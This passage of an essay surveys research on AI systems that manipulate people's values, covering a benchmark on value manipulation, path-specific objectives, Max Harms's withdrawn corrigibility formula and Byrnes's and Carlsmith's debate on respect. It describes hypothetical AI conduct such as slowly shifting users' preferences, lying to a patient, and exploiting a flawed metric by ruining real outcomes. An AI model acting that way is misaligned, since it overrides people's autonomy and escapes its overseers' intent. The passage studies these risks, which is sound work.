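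The behaviour that Sturgeon and colleagues call "avoiding value manipulation" had the highest average score, 42.1%. In these tests, the user holds an unusual value, such as a passion for palindromes, and faces a decision in which honouring it means giving up money or some other conventional benefit. A model scores well if it accepts the value and helps, and loses points if it steers the user towards the conventional benefit. They chose odd but harmless values so that a model's safety training wouldn't affect the result.

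Meta's models averaged 56.2% on these tests and xAI's 52.0%, while Anthropic's came last with 25.1%. When a user asked the model to make an important life decision, such as whether to quit a job, Anthropic's models scored 59.5% for leaving the decision to the user, and xAI's scored 17.8%. A model that does what people ask will tend to do well on the palindromes and badly on the life decisions, because those users are asking it to decide for them. So a developer can't improve both scores by making its models more or less obedient.

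The palindrome tests measure whether a model puts a person's own values ahead of what most people would call her good, which is the issue between the authority view and the benefit view. They don't measure manipulation as most philosophers understand it. A model that openly says "I'd take the money" loses points although it has tricked nobody, and one that goes along with every whim scores well even if it would deceive people elsewhere.

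Agreement about the marking was limited. When 468 people marked 900 of the replies, the marking model's scores matched their average moderately well (0.58 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Individual people matched the average of the others less well (0.32), which may mean that the model is a good judge or that people disagree about what supports agency. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and scores can change quickly between versions. Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% on refusing to act as a user's partner or close friend, while Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%.

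### No credit for changing someone's mind

A developer can try to remove a system's incentive to manipulate, instead of testing the system once it is finished. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a way to do this for "delicate" parts of the world, where it is hard to say what we want and easy to do damage by deliberately interfering. People's preferences and political beliefs are examples.

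The designer first draws a diagram of what affects what. The system's action *a* affects ordinary things, such as which articles a user sees, and delicate things *Z*, such as what she likes. Both affect the system's reward *U*. An ordinary system picks the action with the highest *U*(*a*, *Z*<sub>*a*</sub>), where *Z*<sub>*a*</sub> is what her tastes will be if it takes that action. The designer then chooses a harmless default action *d* and estimates what her tastes would have been under *d*. The new system picks the action with the highest *U*(*a*, *Z*<sub>*d*</sub>), so it is rewarded for everything its action achieves except by changing her tastes.

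Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that earns points for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way would earn 10, but a man is standing on the path. An ordinary robot pushes him into the river and collects the 10. The new robot calculates the value of the short way as if he were still standing there, gets zero, and takes the long way. If he falls in by accident, though, it takes the short way, because it didn't plan his fall.

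This solves part of the problem in Joan's case. Such a system would keep scoring her evenings of gaming at her original 4, however much it predicted she would change, so it would leave her to her writing, which she valued at 10. If a friend got her to like gaming, the system would use her new preference, unlike one that judged everything by her original preferences.

A recommender with no incentive to change its users' tastes can still change them. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on a simulated recommender whose users become more interested in whatever they see. Tastes drifted less than with an ordinary recommender, with no real loss of accuracy, but they still drifted, as they did to some extent even when the recommendations were random. The method is safe only if the delicate thing is also stable, meaning that it can withstand influence that isn't aimed at it. Farquhar and colleagues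 suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable because they already withstand influence from many directions. They admit that stability is hard to prove, and that over more than one step the relevant effects can't be measured by experiment without further assumptions, so the designer needs a good simulation of the user.

How well the design protects the patient depends a lot on what the designer counts as delicate. If only her values are delicate, the adviser gets full credit for lying to her about the death rate, since the lie works through her beliefs. If her beliefs are delicate too, he gets no credit for lying or for correcting her mistakes, so he has no reason to explain anything. Someone would have to add a distinction between good and bad ways of changing her beliefs, because the design doesn't include one.

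### Putting a price on changed values

Max Harms's formula combines his penalty for changing a person's values with a measure of her power, which is roughly how much better things go, by her own values, when she acts on them than when she acts on other values picked at random. In his example, Queen Alice values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She usually orders pizza, and her servants bring what she orders 70% of the time. Her orders get her food worth 44.5 on average and random ones would get her 13.3, so her power is about 31. If the servants always obeyed, it would be about 57. If they ignored her orders, read her face and always brought her favourite, her power would be zero, even though she would eat pizza every day. The adviser who gets the patient the treatment she wants, whatever she says, also leaves her with no power in this sense.

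An AI's score is then

*power it adds* × *similarity of her values to what they would have been if it had done nothing*,

where similarity runs from 0 to 1. Suppose one plan adds 50 units of power and leaves her values alone, and another changes them enough to bring the similarity down to 0.5. The second plan wins if it adds more than 100 units. So the formula puts a price on changing her values, and an AI that could do enough for her would pay it.

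A reader also pointed out that if a cult would have recruited the patient without the AI's help, the formula protects the cult's values. Harms agreed, and added that the AI might even manipulate her on behalf of whoever would otherwise have done so. He suggested comparing her values over only a short period, so that the AI could defend her. But slow changes look harmless over a short period. An AI that made her value a long life 1% more each week would incur almost no penalty in any one week, but after 70 weeks she would value a long life twice as much.

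A year later Harms withdrew the formula because of a worse mistake. The formula measured power as the difference between two outcomes, so an AI could increase the result by making the second outcome terrible. The second outcome was the one in which a person's orders match her values, as they normally do in real life. The AI could therefore score well by being ready to obey in imaginary cases where they didn't match, and ruining the world in real cases where they did. None of the researchers who read the original seem to have noticed the mistake. Harms still thinks aiming for an AI that stays open to correction is promising, but he keeps the formula only as a cautionary tale.

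### Can respect survive a strong goal?

Steven Byrnes similarly worries about slow change in an AI's motives. He would like to build a system with two motives modelled on human ones. The first is a wish for people to feel good, which alone might lead the system to strap everyone to a table on a heroin drip. The second, which is meant to prevent that, is something like pride in following norms and respecting what people want.

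Byrnes fears that the first motive will win. A system with a strong goal doesn't have to override a rule it can get around, and the obvious way to get around respect for people's wishes is to change those wishes. If the system makes people want the drip a little more each year, it can reach its goal without doing anything they object to at the time. Byrnes isn't sure this would happen, but he worries mainly because he can't find a firmer motive to use instead.

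Joe Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote on this, would avoid giving AI systems strong long-term goals beyond those that following instructions safely requires. He hopes to rely on motives against certain actions, so that a system rejects deception without calculating its consequences. He thinks such motives can be imperfect, even quite alien, and still work. Image classifiers don't see as we do, and specially made images can fool them, yet they are reliable enough for many purposes. A small flaw is far more dangerous in a goal that a very powerful system pursues without limit.

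The comparison with pictures is reassuring as long as nobody is looking for images that fool the program. A system with a strong goal would be looking for the equivalent of those images. Carlsmith grants that his reply doesn't address this worry for systems with long-term goals. His disagreement with Byrnes is therefore largely about whether useful systems can do without such goals. Byrnes thinks the kind he studies will need some, because he wants them to solve hard, unsolved problems. If he is right, a motive of respect has to hold up even when the system that has it is capable of finding ways around it and has a goal that gives it reason to look.

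In an earlier essay, Carlsmith says he thinks respecting people with different values involves giving their preferences some weight for their own sake and respecting their boundaries. Respect for boundaries protects the patient better, because someone could change her preferences before giving them weight. Carlsmith imagines a law-abiding group of people who spend all their spare money on making paperclips in their garages. Their neighbours may think this a sad waste, but a liberal leaves them to it because what they do with their own garages is their business. Under a theory that ranks whole states of the world, by contrast, what happens in every garage counts as better or worse. Carlsmith accepts that we may cross a boundary to stop something like child abuse, and that it is often hard to say where a boundary runs. But what happens to the patient's body is among the things most clearly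 within her boundaries.

*Humanity Compatible* (Wright, 2023) proposes building this priority into how an AI interprets people. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that AI systems should be uncertain about what we want and learn it from what we say and do. Wright objects to treating what we want as a set of preferences to satisfy. Suppose a woman refuses a treatment she knows she needs, because she is afraid of the pain. An AI that satisfies preferences may conclude that she "really" wants the treatment, and force or trick her into having it. If she strongly prefers not to be manipulated, it will hold back, but Wright thinks it will still treat her like a child who won't take her medicine. A Kantian AI would accept her refusal, and only then try to help her with her fear.

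Wright thinks we could program a machine to act as if it respected the woman for the right reason, but doesn't think it could really do so. Acting that way may be enough for her, provided the machine still puts respect first when her refusal is about to have serious consequences for her. Helping her is harder, because the same words can be used to ease someone's fear so that she can think again or so that she will say yes. A program that puts respect first still has to distinguish between the two.
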